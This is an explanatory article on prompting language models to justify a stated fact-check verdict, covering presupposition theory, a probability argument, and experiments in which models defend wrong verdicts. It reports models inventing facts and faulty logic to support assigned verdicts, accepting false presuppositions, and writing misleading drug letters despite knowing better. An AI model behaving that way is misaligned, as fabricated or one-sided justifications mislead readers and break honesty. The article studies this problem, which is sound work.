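# Asking a Language Model to Justify a Fact-Check Verdict, and How a Verdict Stated in the Prompt Biases the Explanation

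## How language models are asked to explain fact-check verdicts

Fact-checking is the practice of testing public statements against evidence and publishing the result. Organisations such as PolitiFact, Snopes and Full Fact do this by hand, and for more than a decade computer scientists have tried to automate parts of the work. Current systems rely heavily on large language models, which are programs that write text piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it, and can follow written instructions (prompts). A common prompt gives the model a statement and the ruling on it, and asks only for the reasons, as in "Explain why the claim is false". This is a sensible request when the ruling is right, but when the ruling is wrong, the user is asking the model to defend an error.

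A *claim* is the statement being checked, and the *verdict* is the label a checker gives it. Research datasets mostly use a short list of verdicts, such as supported, refuted and not enough evidence, while fact-checking organisations have their own scales, with grades like "half true" or "missing context". *Evidence* is any information relevant to the claim, such as news reports, official records, statistics or expert testimony. The *explanation* is the text that gives reasons for the verdict, which many papers call a justification or a rationale.

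For example, the claim "The Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile" would get the verdict "false". The evidence could be a map, or an encyclopedia entry that places the Giza plateau on the river's west bank. The explanation connects the evidence to the verdict. The Sphinx stands on the plateau, which is west of the river, so the claim has the direction backwards. If "east" were changed to "west", the same evidence would support a verdict of "true".

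*Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) surveys 199 papers and divides automated fact-checking into detecting claims, retrieving evidence, verifying the claim and generating an explanation. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for fact-checking software. The competition's version of the process also includes searching for earlier checks of the same claim. In 2026 the competition added a last step, in which the software writes the full article that a fact-checker would publish.

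One model can find evidence, decide on a verdict, and explain it in a single reply. Designers can also split these jobs among several programs or leave the verdict to a person. The division matters for the explanation because it determines what information the explaining model has when it starts to write.

### Three ways to word the request

The designer can put the verdict into the prompt and ask for the explanation alone:

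```
Claim: The Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile.
Evidence: [passages]
Verdict: False
Explain why the claim is false.
```

A *verdict-stating prompt* gives the model a verdict and asks it to explain that verdict. Researchers have published templates for such prompts since at least 2023. In *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested the chatbots of the time on several steps of fact-checking and printed two templates for the explanation step. One is a form that lists the claim, evidence and label and leaves the justification for the model to fill in. The other puts the label in a sentence about how the claim relates to the evidence. Both require an explanation of "how the label is predicted by the given evidence" that is consistent with that evidence. Neither includes instructions for cases where the evidence contradicts the label.

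In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) used the same arrangement to study whether models cite their sources correctly. For each of 100 claims, they gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the claim, its "veracity" (their word for the verdict) and numbered evidence passages. They prompted the models for an explanation "based on the given veracity and list of reasons" in an "unbiased and journalistic tone". In the printed example, the claim that the typical anglerfish is seven feet long is followed by the line "Veracity: False", and the model continues after the word "Explanation". In half of the set-ups the model also selected the evidence, and the selection prompt included the verdict too, so the verdict could influence which passages the model used as well as how it interpreted them.

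The article-writing task in the 2026 CheckThat! competition supplies the claim, the verdict and the evidence, and Struß and colleagues state that verifying the claim is not part of the task. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a report by one of the competing teams, says the article should end with a conclusion "that aligns with the assigned veracity label". In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, Truong and Tian (2026) give the model the fact-checker's verdict under the heading "Original rating". They call this technique verdict anchoring because the model then writes "toward a known conclusion". The organisers' baseline, a plain prompt to GPT-5-mini, also includes the verdict.

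An *open prompt* leaves the verdict to the model. Usually it asks for verdict and explanation together:

```
Claim: The Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile.
Evidence: [passages]
Is the claim true or false? Give your verdict, then explain it.
```

*AutoHall* (2023) has an early prompt that leaves the verdict to the model, requesting an answer and then the reasons under the neutral question "Why is the given claim true or false?" The prompt in *AfrIFact* (2026), a study of fact-checking in African languages, lists a field for veracity and then one for justification. When the prompt doesn't state a verdict, researchers can test whether the model's own verdict is stable and whether it fits the rest of the reply. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific claims, ran every input three times and counted how often the model reached the same verdict. In the system behind *Where Do Fact-Checking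 Errors Arise?* (2026), the model returns a verdict, a stance for each passage and a justification, and the software replaces the verdict with "not enough information" if it does not fit the stances.

The order can also run the other way, with the explanation before the verdict:

```
Claim: The Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile.
Evidence: [passages]
Set out what the evidence shows about the claim. Then give your verdict.
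```

A language model writes from left to right, so if the verdict comes first, the explanation has to continue from it, even when the model chose that verdict itself. If the reasoning comes first, the verdict can depend on it. Cao and colleagues found that adding "Think step by step" to a prompt for verdicts raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on real-world claims from 56.6% to 72.4%. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) prompts the model to split a claim into parts, mark each part as supported, refuted, mixed or unproven, and only then apply rules for the overall verdict.

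The order of fields in a template does not always show whether the verdict or the reasoning comes first. The output format in *Halu-J* (2024) lists "reasoning" before "factuality", but the instructions also require the reply to open with a short assertion of whether the claim is true, so the verdict still comes first. Many recent models also reason at length before their visible reply, so they may settle the fields in a different order from the one in which they write them.

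### Why designers state the verdict

Language models are often asked to explain a verdict that a person has already reached. In the task defined by *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan, Corney and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checker gives the software a claim *C*, its verdict *V* and the evidence *E* consulted for it, and the software returns an article *D*. Writing up a finished investigation takes professionals a good deal of time, and a fact-checker who wants help with the writing has no obvious reason to let the software reconsider the verdict. But one of the four professionals interviewed for the paper had seen models make up arguments and web addresses "just to satisfy the veracity of the claim", even when the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

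Readers need reasons as well as labels. Xing and colleagues argue that a bare "false" persuades few people and can strengthen the false belief. They take the second point from a 2012 review, but the case for giving reasons does not depend on it. They have in mind an explainer attached to a separate program that classifies claims, as "a layer of interpretability". That program can be wrong. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares seven systems on 500 real claims, and the most accurate, HerO, got 75.2% of the verdicts right, so an explainer attached to it would have received a wrong verdict about one time in four. Because the explainer receives only the label from the classifier, it can make a case for that label but cannot report why the classifier chose it.

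Models are also asked to justify verdicts to produce training data, because human-written explanations are scarce, especially outside English. Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, collected 5,170 French and 3,555 German claims with their published fact-checks, then had models extract the evidence and write justifications that align with each verdict. Professionals gave the verdicts, so most are presumably right. But if every justification supports its verdict, a model trained on the dataset gets no examples of explanations that dispute the verdict they are paired with.

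Finally, designers expect stating the verdict in the prompt to improve the output. Truong and Tian compared a plain prompt with their verdict-anchored one on 200 claims, using a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Citation precision, roughly the share of citations that are correct, rose from 0.051 to 0.210, and citation recall rose from 0.138 to 0.304. Agreement with a professional's article on the same claim barely changed, from 0.298 to 0.311. Truong and Tian guess that a model has more capacity left for citing properly when it doesn't have to work out the conclusion. They may be right, but they describe the comparison prompt only as "plain", and other differences in wording could account for part of the gain.

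The competition's scores are a weak guide to reasoning. Galat and Rizoiu (2026, *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*) came second with a fixed template that contained no model-written prose. They had found that every version in which a model wrote the text scored lower.

### One request, two claims

The prompt "Explain why the claim is false" presupposes that the claim is false and asks only for the reasons. In the Sphinx example, the claim with "east" is false, and a model can answer the prompt with facts found in any atlas. The claim with "west" is true, so the same prompt has no good answer.

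A model asked to explain why it is false that the Sphinx is west of the Nile can point out that the claim is true, or it can write an explanation anyway. It does not always need to invent facts to do so. The Nile's channel has shifted over the centuries, and someone in a Cairo suburb might describe the Sphinx by its distance from the city without mentioning the river. A fluent paragraph could present such facts as evidence against the claim, and a reader who checked each one would find no error. The reverse case is a prompt that asks the model to explain why it is true that the Sphinx is east of the Nile.

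If the prompt also contains a passage that puts Giza on the west bank, the instruction and the evidence conflict, and the reply shows which one the model followed. Without such a passage, the model has only what it learned in training. That should be enough for the Sphinx claim, so ignorance would be an unlikely explanation if the model defended the wrong verdict. Most claims that fact-checkers handle are less clear-cut. The model may not know the answer, or the claim may be partly right, so that true facts can support either verdict.

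### AVeriTeC, a test set of real claims

Many researchers use AVeriTeC (Automated Verification of Textual Claims) for experiments on claims that people have actually disputed. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) drew its 4,568 claims from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim has one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. The evidence for each claim is a set of questions, about 2.6 on average, with answers from web pages. A short explanation shows how the answers lead to the verdict.

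The human explanations in AVeriTeC were written by people who chose their own verdicts. One annotator extracted the claim from a published fact-check. Another turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from documents older than the claim, and chose a provisional verdict. A third saw only the claim, questions and answers, not the fact-check or the provisional verdict, then chose a verdict and wrote the explanation. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they still differed, the claim was dropped. When a second team annotated 100 of the claims again, agreement on the verdict was 0.619, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so even careful people with web access disagree on a fair number of real claims.

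AVeriTeC has 3,068 claims for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for testing, split in order of date. Because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look doubtful, 62.0% of the test claims are refuted and 25.5% are supported, with the rest split almost evenly between the other two verdicts. A template fixed at "Explain why the claim is false" would therefore suit about six in ten test claims. The newest claims date from December 2021. The training data of models built since then may include the original fact-checks, so a model that resists a wrong verdict may be reproducing a memorized answer instead of using the evidence.

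AVeriTeC also included an early test of whether knowing the verdict helps. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained a small model to write explanations from the claim and the evidence, then tried adding the verdict that their system had predicted. They saw no improvement, though the predictions were often wrong. Given the annotators' own evidence, their model scored 0.28 on METEOR, a measure of word overlap with the human explanation. Cao and colleagues report 0.31 for GPT-3.5-turbo with the label in its prompt and no worked examples. They compare this with a baseline of 0.11, but that baseline system had to find its own evidence and scored zero whenever it failed. The advantage over 0.28 is slight, and may be due to GPT-3.5-turbo being a more capable model rather than to the label. Word overlap is also a crude measure, because an explanation of the wrong verdict would score fairly well if it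 repeated the right names, dates and figures.

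## What a stated verdict does to the request and to the output

"Explain why the claim is false" assumes that the claim is false. Linguists call this kind of assumption a *presupposition*, and they test for one by negating the sentence and checking whether the assumption remains. "Don't explain why the claim is false" cancels the request, but a listener will still assume that the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) calls this survival under negation the hallmark of presupposition. For example, "It's the knave that stole the tarts" and "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" both take for granted that somebody stole them.

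"Explain whether the claim is false" contains no such assumption, because someone can follow the instruction and reach either conclusion. A whether-question sets out its possible answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, and "the claim is not false" is one of them. Whether-questions still presuppose some things. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place, and "Is the claim true or false?" presupposes that the claim is one or the other. The second presupposition suits the Sphinx claim, but not a claim that is half right or one that nobody has the evidence to settle.

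"Explain why..." is a command, and commands are neither true nor false. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, a course page from Eastern Illinois University, therefore identifies what a command presupposes by pairing it with two statements, "I will do it" and "I will not do it". The command presupposes whatever both statements presuppose. "I will explain why the claim is false" and "I will not explain why the claim is false" both presuppose that the claim is false, so a model that merely declines the request has not disputed the verdict. To dispute it, the model has to deny the presupposition, as a driver would by answering "Drive below the speed limit!" with "There is no speed limit on this road".

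Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On this theory, "Why is the claim false?" has a topic (the claim is false) and a set of alternatives to it (the claim is true, or the evidence is insufficient). If the topic is untrue, the question does not arise, and the right response is to correct the question. The theory also allows a question to arise but have no answer, because nothing relevant to the topic is true. A fact-checking prompt can put a model in a similar position when the verdict is right but the supplied evidence contains no reason for it. If the model produces an explanation anyway, its reasons have to come from outside that evidence.

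### Accommodation

People often presuppose things that their listeners don't know. If a speaker mentions "Fred's sister" to someone who didn't know Fred had one, the listener will usually just accept that he does. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described presuppositions in terms of *common ground*, the information that the parties to a conversation treat as shared. In 1974, he and the linguist Lauri Karttunen both discussed how listeners extend the common ground to fit what they have just heard. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named this process *accommodation*. His rule is that if someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and "provided that nobody objects".

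Lewis contrasts presupposition accommodation with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of the required four has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. In conversation, what is presupposed changes to make the remark acceptable, unless a listener objects ("But France has three kings!"). *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2008) describes this adjustment as happening "quietly and without fuss". That matters for fact-checking because an explanation that accommodates a wrong verdict contains no sign that anyone considered the alternative.

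Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron note in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?* that controversial or surprising presuppositions are hard to accommodate. If a stranger says "I have to take my dog to the vet," listeners accept that the stranger has a dog, but they would question "my penguin." Verdicts on disputed claims are controversial almost by definition, so a person with reason to doubt one would probably object.

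Language models are less dependable. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) give the penguin example in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each presupposing that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference, such as giving a speech or performing a magic show. They chose assumptions they expected any human listener to reject, and put each question to three models three times. GPT-4o rejected the assumption in 84% of its replies, Llama 3 8B in 16% and Mistral 7B in 2%. Mistral accepted it in 92% of replies and Llama in 50%. Most of Llama's other replies were too vague to classify.

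In a companion study, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested whether models accept false assumptions because they lack the relevant knowledge. They took the recorded positions of four German parties on 38 issues and asked about them in two ways. A direct question had the form "Is it true that the party is in favour of this?" A loaded question had the form "Did the voters discover that the party is in favour of this?", where the party's real position was the opposite. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly, but it rejected the false assumption in only 38.1% of its replies to loaded ones and accepted it in 41.4%. It did better on loaded questions when it had answered the matching direct questions correctly, but even where it had done so all six times, it rejected the loaded version all three times in just 53% of cases.

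The same model therefore objected in 84% of replies in one study and 38% in the other. The obvious difference is how plausible the claims were. A magic show at a rival's conference is absurd, but a party could easily hold the opposite view on border controls, and most claims that reach fact-checkers are more like the one about border controls. Grammar may also play a part, since the loaded questions all used verbs like "discover", which GPT-4o had handled particularly badly in the conference study. Neither study used "explain why", and the models date from spring 2024.

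### What drops out of the calculation

Some prompts state the verdict in a line such as "Verdict: False" rather than in a why-clause, so they assert it instead of presupposing it. The stated verdict still changes the output, for a reason that has little to do with grammar.

Call the claim *c*, the evidence *E*, the verdict *v* and the explanation *e*. A model that produces both a verdict and an explanation gives every possible pair some probability, and the rules of probability allow that number to be split in two:

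p(v, e | c, E) = p(v | c, E) · p(e | v, c, E)

The vertical bar means "given". The verdict factor, p(v | c, E), is the chance that the model gives a certain verdict after reading the claim and the evidence. The explanation factor, p(e | v, c, E), is the chance that it writes a certain explanation after that verdict. The model draws a verdict and then an explanation when an open prompt puts the verdict first. It draws only the explanation when the prompt states the verdict, because the user has already set *v* to *v\**.

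Take the true claim that the Sphinx lies west of the Nile, with a map in the evidence, and suppose that the model would call it false in 2 runs out of 100. Under the open prompt, about two readers in a hundred would get an argument that the claim is false. Now put "false" in the prompt. The probabilities of all the possible explanations still have to add up to 1, so every reader gets a text written to follow the word "false". Rearranging the formula shows what has happened to the model's doubt:

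p(e | v\*, c, E) = p(v\*, e | c, E) / p(v\* | c, E)

Dividing by 0.02, the probability of "false" under the open prompt, makes each explanation that follows "false" fifty times as probable as it was under that prompt. The output doesn't show that the verdict was so improbable, and the explanation can be as fluent and assured as one for a verdict that the model would have reached 98 times out of 100.

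When the prompt states a verdict, the reader can learn the model's own estimate only if the model disputes the verdict, though heavy hedging would also convey some doubt if the reader noticed it. Some of the texts that can follow "Verdict: False" dispute it, and a model that has read the map may write one of them. The *compliance rate* is the share of cases in which the model instead writes an explanation that supports the stated verdict. In later experiments, the rate for wrong verdicts varies a great deal.

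The compliance rate determines how much a reader can learn from an explanation that contains no objection. Suppose 250 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the model objects to 40% of the wrong verdicts and 4% of the right ones. It will write supporting explanations for 150 wrong verdicts and 720 right ones. Of these 870 verdicts, 17% are wrong, compared with 25% of the original 1,000. If the model complied equally often with right and wrong verdicts, the figure would stay at 25%, and the explanations would be no evidence for the verdicts they support.

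For simplicity, the formula treats *v* the same whether the user or the model wrote it. But chat models receive the user's words and their own as separate turns, and developers train them to treat the two differently. A model may defer more to a verdict from the user than to one it has just written, or it may dispute the user's verdict more readily. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

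### Reasoning and rationalization

A model can also write the explanation first and then draw the verdict, which makes the split p(e | c, E) · p(v | e, c, E). *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) compared the two orders on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In the *reasoning* set-up, an early GPT model saw the question and the choices, followed by the words "commonsense says", and wrote an explanation before an answer was chosen. In the *rationalization* set-up, the text also contained the answer, followed by "because".

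The explanations written without the answer helped a second model choose an answer, raising its accuracy on the development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. Rajani and colleagues held that the rationalizations could not count as commonsense reasoning, because the model already had the answer when it wrote them. They still found the rationalizations to be of "interestingly good quality", so a reader could not rely on bad prose to identify one. The human explanations in the training data had the same weakness, because crowd workers saw the correct answer before explaining why it was the most appropriate. Even the "reasoning" model therefore learned from people who were justifying an answer they had been given.

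In that experiment, the model rationalized an answer that was at least meant to be a prediction from the same system. But when the prompt states the verdict, the model explains a decision it never made.

### Why models go along

Models probably justify a stated verdict partly because of the text they learned from. In published fact-checks, a sentence announcing why a claim is false is followed by reasons, and hardly ever by a finding that the claim is true. A model that has learned to continue such text will tend to supply reasons for the verdict in the prompt.

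Training to follow instructions pushes in the same direction. Developers show a model many requests with good replies, then reward the replies that human raters or grading programs prefer. When a request asks for an explanation, an objection looks like a failure to do the job, and a rater who doesn't know the facts can't tell a justified objection from an unhelpful one. Accepting what a request presupposes is also right most of the time. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 real questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13% of them. If training requests are similar, a model that never objects will do well on about seven out of eight.

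A verdict also reaches the model in the same form as instructions that the user is entitled to give. Lewis points out that when someone in charge tells a subordinate that an action is permitted, saying so makes it permitted. A user who asks for 200 words and a neutral tone has that kind of authority, and the model should comply. The user may write "Verdict: False" beside those instructions, but writing it doesn't make the claim false.

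This account of training is an inference, though it fits what researchers have seen. *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, a news release from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, reports that models such as GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to object. Training can also produce the opposite fault. In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson complains of replies that keep returning to whether there was a diagnosis when the user wants to know what follows from it, and he blames training that rewards caution. How readily a model objects therefore depends on what its developers reward.

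### Three biases that are easy to confuse with this one

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. For example, a user writes, "I'm fairly sure the Sphinx is east of the Nile. Am I right?", and the model wrongly agrees. That user asked for the model's judgement. A prompt that states a verdict asks only for an explanation, and the verdict may come from software rather than from a person the model could flatter. The two behaviours can share a cause in training, and Mass General Brigham uses "sycophantic" broadly enough to cover both. But a developer could stop a model from flattering users' opinions without stopping it from justifying any verdict it is given.

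Changing "Is this claim true?" to "Is the following claim true?" doesn't change the meaning, so any effect on the verdict is an error. Replacing "Explain why the claim is true" with "Explain why the claim is false" changes the task, so the output should change somewhat. Researchers who reword requests therefore have to separate the effect of a new assumption from the noise that any rewording causes.

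Models can also misreport their own reasoning. Suppose a model under an open prompt calls a claim false because it has memorized the original fact-check, but then cites the supplied passages as its reason. Its explanation is *unfaithful*, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached the verdict. Under a verdict-stating prompt, the model doesn't reach a verdict itself, so its explanation can't be unfaithful in this sense. The explanation can still be wrong about the evidence, and a publisher can still mislead readers by presenting it as the system's reason for the rating.

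### When it is right to state the verdict

A good argument for stating the verdict in the prompt is that it is often the best evidence the model has, so the model should not ignore it. A professional fact-checker may have phoned witnesses, read court files and consulted specialists, while the model has only a few passages.

A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Suppose that a claim is either true or false, that a checker gives the right verdict in a share *a* of cases, and that the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the evidence the model has read. When the checker says "false", the odds that the claim is false change as follows:

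odds afterwards = odds beforehand × a / (1 − a)

| Chance that the claim is false, judged from the evidence alone | After "false" from a checker who is right 95% of the time | After "false" from a classifier that is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 75% |
| 30% | 89% | 56% |
| 2% | 28% | 6% |

The defence is right that a model leaning towards "true" should defer to the good checker. But when the evidence contains a map that settles the matter against the verdict, even the good checker has more likely than not made a mistake, perhaps by attaching the label to the wrong claim. A model that complies with every stated verdict behaves as if *a* were 1. The argument supports giving the verdict a lot of weight, but it doesn't justify a prompt that leaves no room for an objection.

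Defenders can also cite tests by Wang and colleagues of several methods for making models challenge false presuppositions. The methods that caught the most false presuppositions also tended to reject the most true ones. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash without outside evidence recognised 93 of 100 false presuppositions as false, but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. With web search, it caught 96 of the false ones and accepted 36 of the true ones. It did much better on questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database, where web search brought its acceptance of true presuppositions to 76%. When Wang and colleagues weighted the results as if 13% of questions contained a false presupposition, answering directly, with no special check, performed best. The 13% figure comes from a small sample of general chat. If a source got a quarter of its verdicts wrong, missed errors would count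 almost twice as much, and the ranking might change.

The defence depends on several conditions. The source of the verdict must be more reliable than the model on the kind of claim in question and have information that the model lacks. If both worked from the same passages, the verdict adds less than the table suggests. The prompt must also include the evidence that decided the verdict. Otherwise the model has to find its own reasons, and it may invent them even when the verdict is right. The prompt must preserve the meaning of the checker's label, which a template fails to do if it converts "missing context" to "false". An editor must check the draft for conflicts between the verdict and the evidence, or the model must be allowed to report them. Readers also need to know that the verdict came first, so that they do not mistake the explanation for a second opinion.

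A fact-checker who has finished an investigation, supplies the notes and edits the draft can meet nearly all of these conditions. An explainer attached to an automatic classifier usually can't, because the classifier is often wrong, may have read the same passages as the explainer, and produces a label that doesn't show how close the decision was. Claims that the classifier scored at 51% and 99% false both reach the explainer as "Verdict: False".

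## Experiments that give the model the wrong verdict

A researcher can measure the compliance rate for wrong verdicts by giving them to a model and counting how often it defends them. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, ran a test of this kind on AVeriTeC's development set of 500 claims. The model, LLaDA-8B, received each claim with the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, and the only possible verdicts were "supported" and "refuted". Devasier fixed the wrong verdict in the model's output and had the model fill in an explanation around it.

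LLaDA defended the wrong verdict in 56% of cases. In the other 44%, it wrote an explanation that contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. The 56% consists of explanations with faulty logic (37% of all cases), invented facts (13%) and other failures (6%). Another language model sorted the explanations into categories that Devasier drew up after reading about 50 of them. One category was cherry-picking, the selective use of true evidence, but the paper gives no separate figure for it. That figure would be useful because readers would find cherry-picking harder to catch than an invented fact.

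One true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a US Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The evidence, a single question and answer, established that she had been confirmed but gave no date. With "refuted" fixed in the output, LLaDA could not deny the confirmation without contradicting the evidence, so it disputed the date and wrote, "She was confirmed on September 26, 2020." The model made up this confirmation date, although September 26 was the day President Trump announced her nomination. A reader who compared the explanation with the evidence would find no conflict.

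In a second example, the explanation relies on bad logic. The claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes, but according to the evidence, the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda. When LLaDA was made to support this false claim, it generated the argument that the region's absence from the agenda indicated its removal. A careful reader could catch this error from the evidence alone.

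### How far the 56% applies to ordinary models

LLaDA is a *masked diffusion model*. It starts with a reply in which every position is blank, predicts a word for each blank, keeps the prediction with the highest probability, and repeats until no blanks remain. Unlike a model that writes from left to right, it can base each prediction on words on either side of the blank, so an experimenter can put a word anywhere in the reply and have the model fill in the rest.

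This made the experiment possible, but it also makes the result hard to apply to prompts that state a verdict. Devasier put the wrong verdict in the model's reply, not in the user's request. The user hadn't said the claim was false or asked LLaDA to explain why, so LLaDA could contradict the verdict without disobeying an instruction. A prompt such as "Explain why the claim is false" does give the model an instruction, which could raise its compliance rate above 56%. Consistent with this, *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

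Other features of the experiment could have raised the rate. LLaDA had to fit its explanation into about 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words, in a template where the verdict was already filled in. An ordinary chat model can write a paragraph explaining why it disagrees. Devasier also reports no matching test with correct verdicts fixed in place, so it is hard to tell how many of the logical errors came from the wrong verdict and how many a small model would have made anyway. Devasier cautions that larger models, and models of other kinds, may behave differently.

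### Bad explanations also change verdicts

Devasier then ran the test in reverse, putting the explanations written for wrong verdicts back into the output and having LLaDA fill in the verdict. Devasier blanked out words that would have revealed the verdict, such as "true", "supported" and "incorrectly". LLaDA chose the right verdict for 57.3% of claims, compared with 86.2% when it wrote both the verdict and the explanation freely. With the human explanations from AVeriTeC, it got 97.1% right.

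The bad explanations lowered accuracy mostly on claims that the evidence supports, though accuracy on refuted claims fell too. LLaDA got only 17.2% of the supported claims right, against 73.4% of the refuted ones. Its overall accuracy was 57.3%, which implies that about 29% of the claims were supported. A program that ignored the claims and answered "refuted" every time would have scored about 71%, higher than LLaDA did with the bad explanations.

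Devasier attributes the gap to the language of fact-checking. Arguments against a claim use words like "hoax" and "satire", which remain clear after the blanking, while arguments for a claim use words like "confirmed", which mean little without their context. The model also seems to treat a claim under scrutiny as probably false. Both explanations are plausible and suggest that part of the 17.2% comes from the blanking rather than the quality of the reasoning.

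In another experiment, Devasier prevented LLaDA from finalizing its verdict until it had filled in a given share of the reply. Accuracy was 86.6% with a 25% delay, then fell to 79.2% at 50%, 73.8% at 75% and 71.9% at 90%. The model often had the right verdict early but dropped it as its own faulty explanation built up, which Devasier calls *refinement drift*. The 25% delay made no difference because the first quarter of the reply consisted mostly of the output format's brackets and field names.

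This might suggest that a model should always give its verdict first, but simply asking for a different order had little effect:

| Model | Accuracy with the verdict first | Accuracy with the explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning | 89.5% | 88.0% |

The largest difference is 2.8 points, which could be due to chance in single runs on a few hundred claims. LLaDA settled on its verdict within the first few steps whichever order the prompt requested, and Qwen3 reasoned at length before writing either field. The task was also fairly easy, with good evidence and only two possible verdicts. Under those conditions, whether the model was free to choose the verdict mattered much more than where the verdict appeared in the reply.

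### An older dispute about labels

Well before chatbots became common, researchers disagreed about whether an explanation should depend on a given label. They mostly worked on *natural language inference*, a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The task resembles fact-checking, with the first sentence as the evidence and the second as the claim.

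In *LIREx*, Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) examined programs that wrote a separate explanation for each possible label. In their example, the first sentence says that a man is playing the drums, and the second says that he is playing a musical instrument. Given the correct label, "entailment", the program writes that drums are a musical instrument. Given "contradiction", it writes that a man playing the drums "isn't playing a musical instrument". Given "neutral", it writes that drumming does not always involve playing a musical instrument. Zhao and Vydiswaran called such explanations spurious and argued that the label leads the program to write a certain kind of sentence, a denial for "contradiction" and a hedge for "neutral", whether or not it makes sense.

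They hid the label from the program that writes the explanation. A separate program used the label to choose important words in the second sentence and put them in brackets. The explanation program saw both sentences, with the brackets, but not the label. The label could still influence the explanation through the choice of marked words, but the program no longer had to write a denial to match it. Another program then picked the most plausible of the three explanations. The whole system labelled 91.87% of sentence pairs correctly, only 0.32 percentage points more than a version without explanations.

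Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, trained one model to predict a label and another to explain it. They wanted the explanation to depend on the label as strongly as possible, so during training they sometimes hid the label and rewarded the explainer for being as uncertain as possible about what to write. They then gave the trained explainer every possible label for each input and counted how often all the explanations differed. On average, they all differed for 93.7% of inputs when training included hidden labels and for 87.7% when it didn't. The figure was 72.6% for a model that wrote the label and explanation together.

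Zhao and Vydiswaran considered an explanation good if it was plausible and relevant, so a wrong label should not get a good one. Veerubhotla and colleagues instead wanted explanations to be *faithful*, by which they meant giving the reasoning behind the predicted label, even if the prediction was wrong. In an appendix, they discuss an explanation that gives wrong reasoning for an incorrect label, and comment that "this behavior is still desired for an interpretable system". The three explanations in the drums example would pass their test because they differ from one another.

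Their position makes sense for a developer looking for a model's mistakes. If a model predicts "contradiction" for the drummer and explains that drums are not instruments, the developer learns something about the error. But this works only if the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction and the developer can see that the reasoning is bad. When the prompt states the verdict, the explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached a prediction, and a member of the public may not spot the bad reasoning, so Zhao and Vydiswaran's standard is better for published fact-checks.

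### Models that know the answer

LLaDA may have defended some wrong verdicts because it did not know they were wrong. Several newer studies of ordinary instruction-tuned models have checked for this. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the Mass General Brigham news release, used medicines sold under both a brand name and a generic name. Earlier work by the same group had shown that the models could match the two names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked the models for a persuasive letter saying that one had new side effects and that people should take the other instead, although both names refer to the same drug.

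GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most requests, but only 21 of the 50. When the prompt explicitly allowed rejection, GPT-4 rejected 32 requests and GPT-4o rejected 31. Their knowledge was the same with both prompts, so ignorance can't explain why they complied every time without that permission.

The request was not quite logically impossible, because a manufacturer can recall one brand of a drug over a bad batch. But the models had no information about such a recall, so to write a letter announcing new side effects, they had to make them up. The task also differs from explaining a verdict, since it involved no evidence and explicitly asked for persuasion. Chen and colleagues mention "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol" as a request a patient might make. It has the same form as "Explain why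 the claim is false", but they tested the letter request instead.

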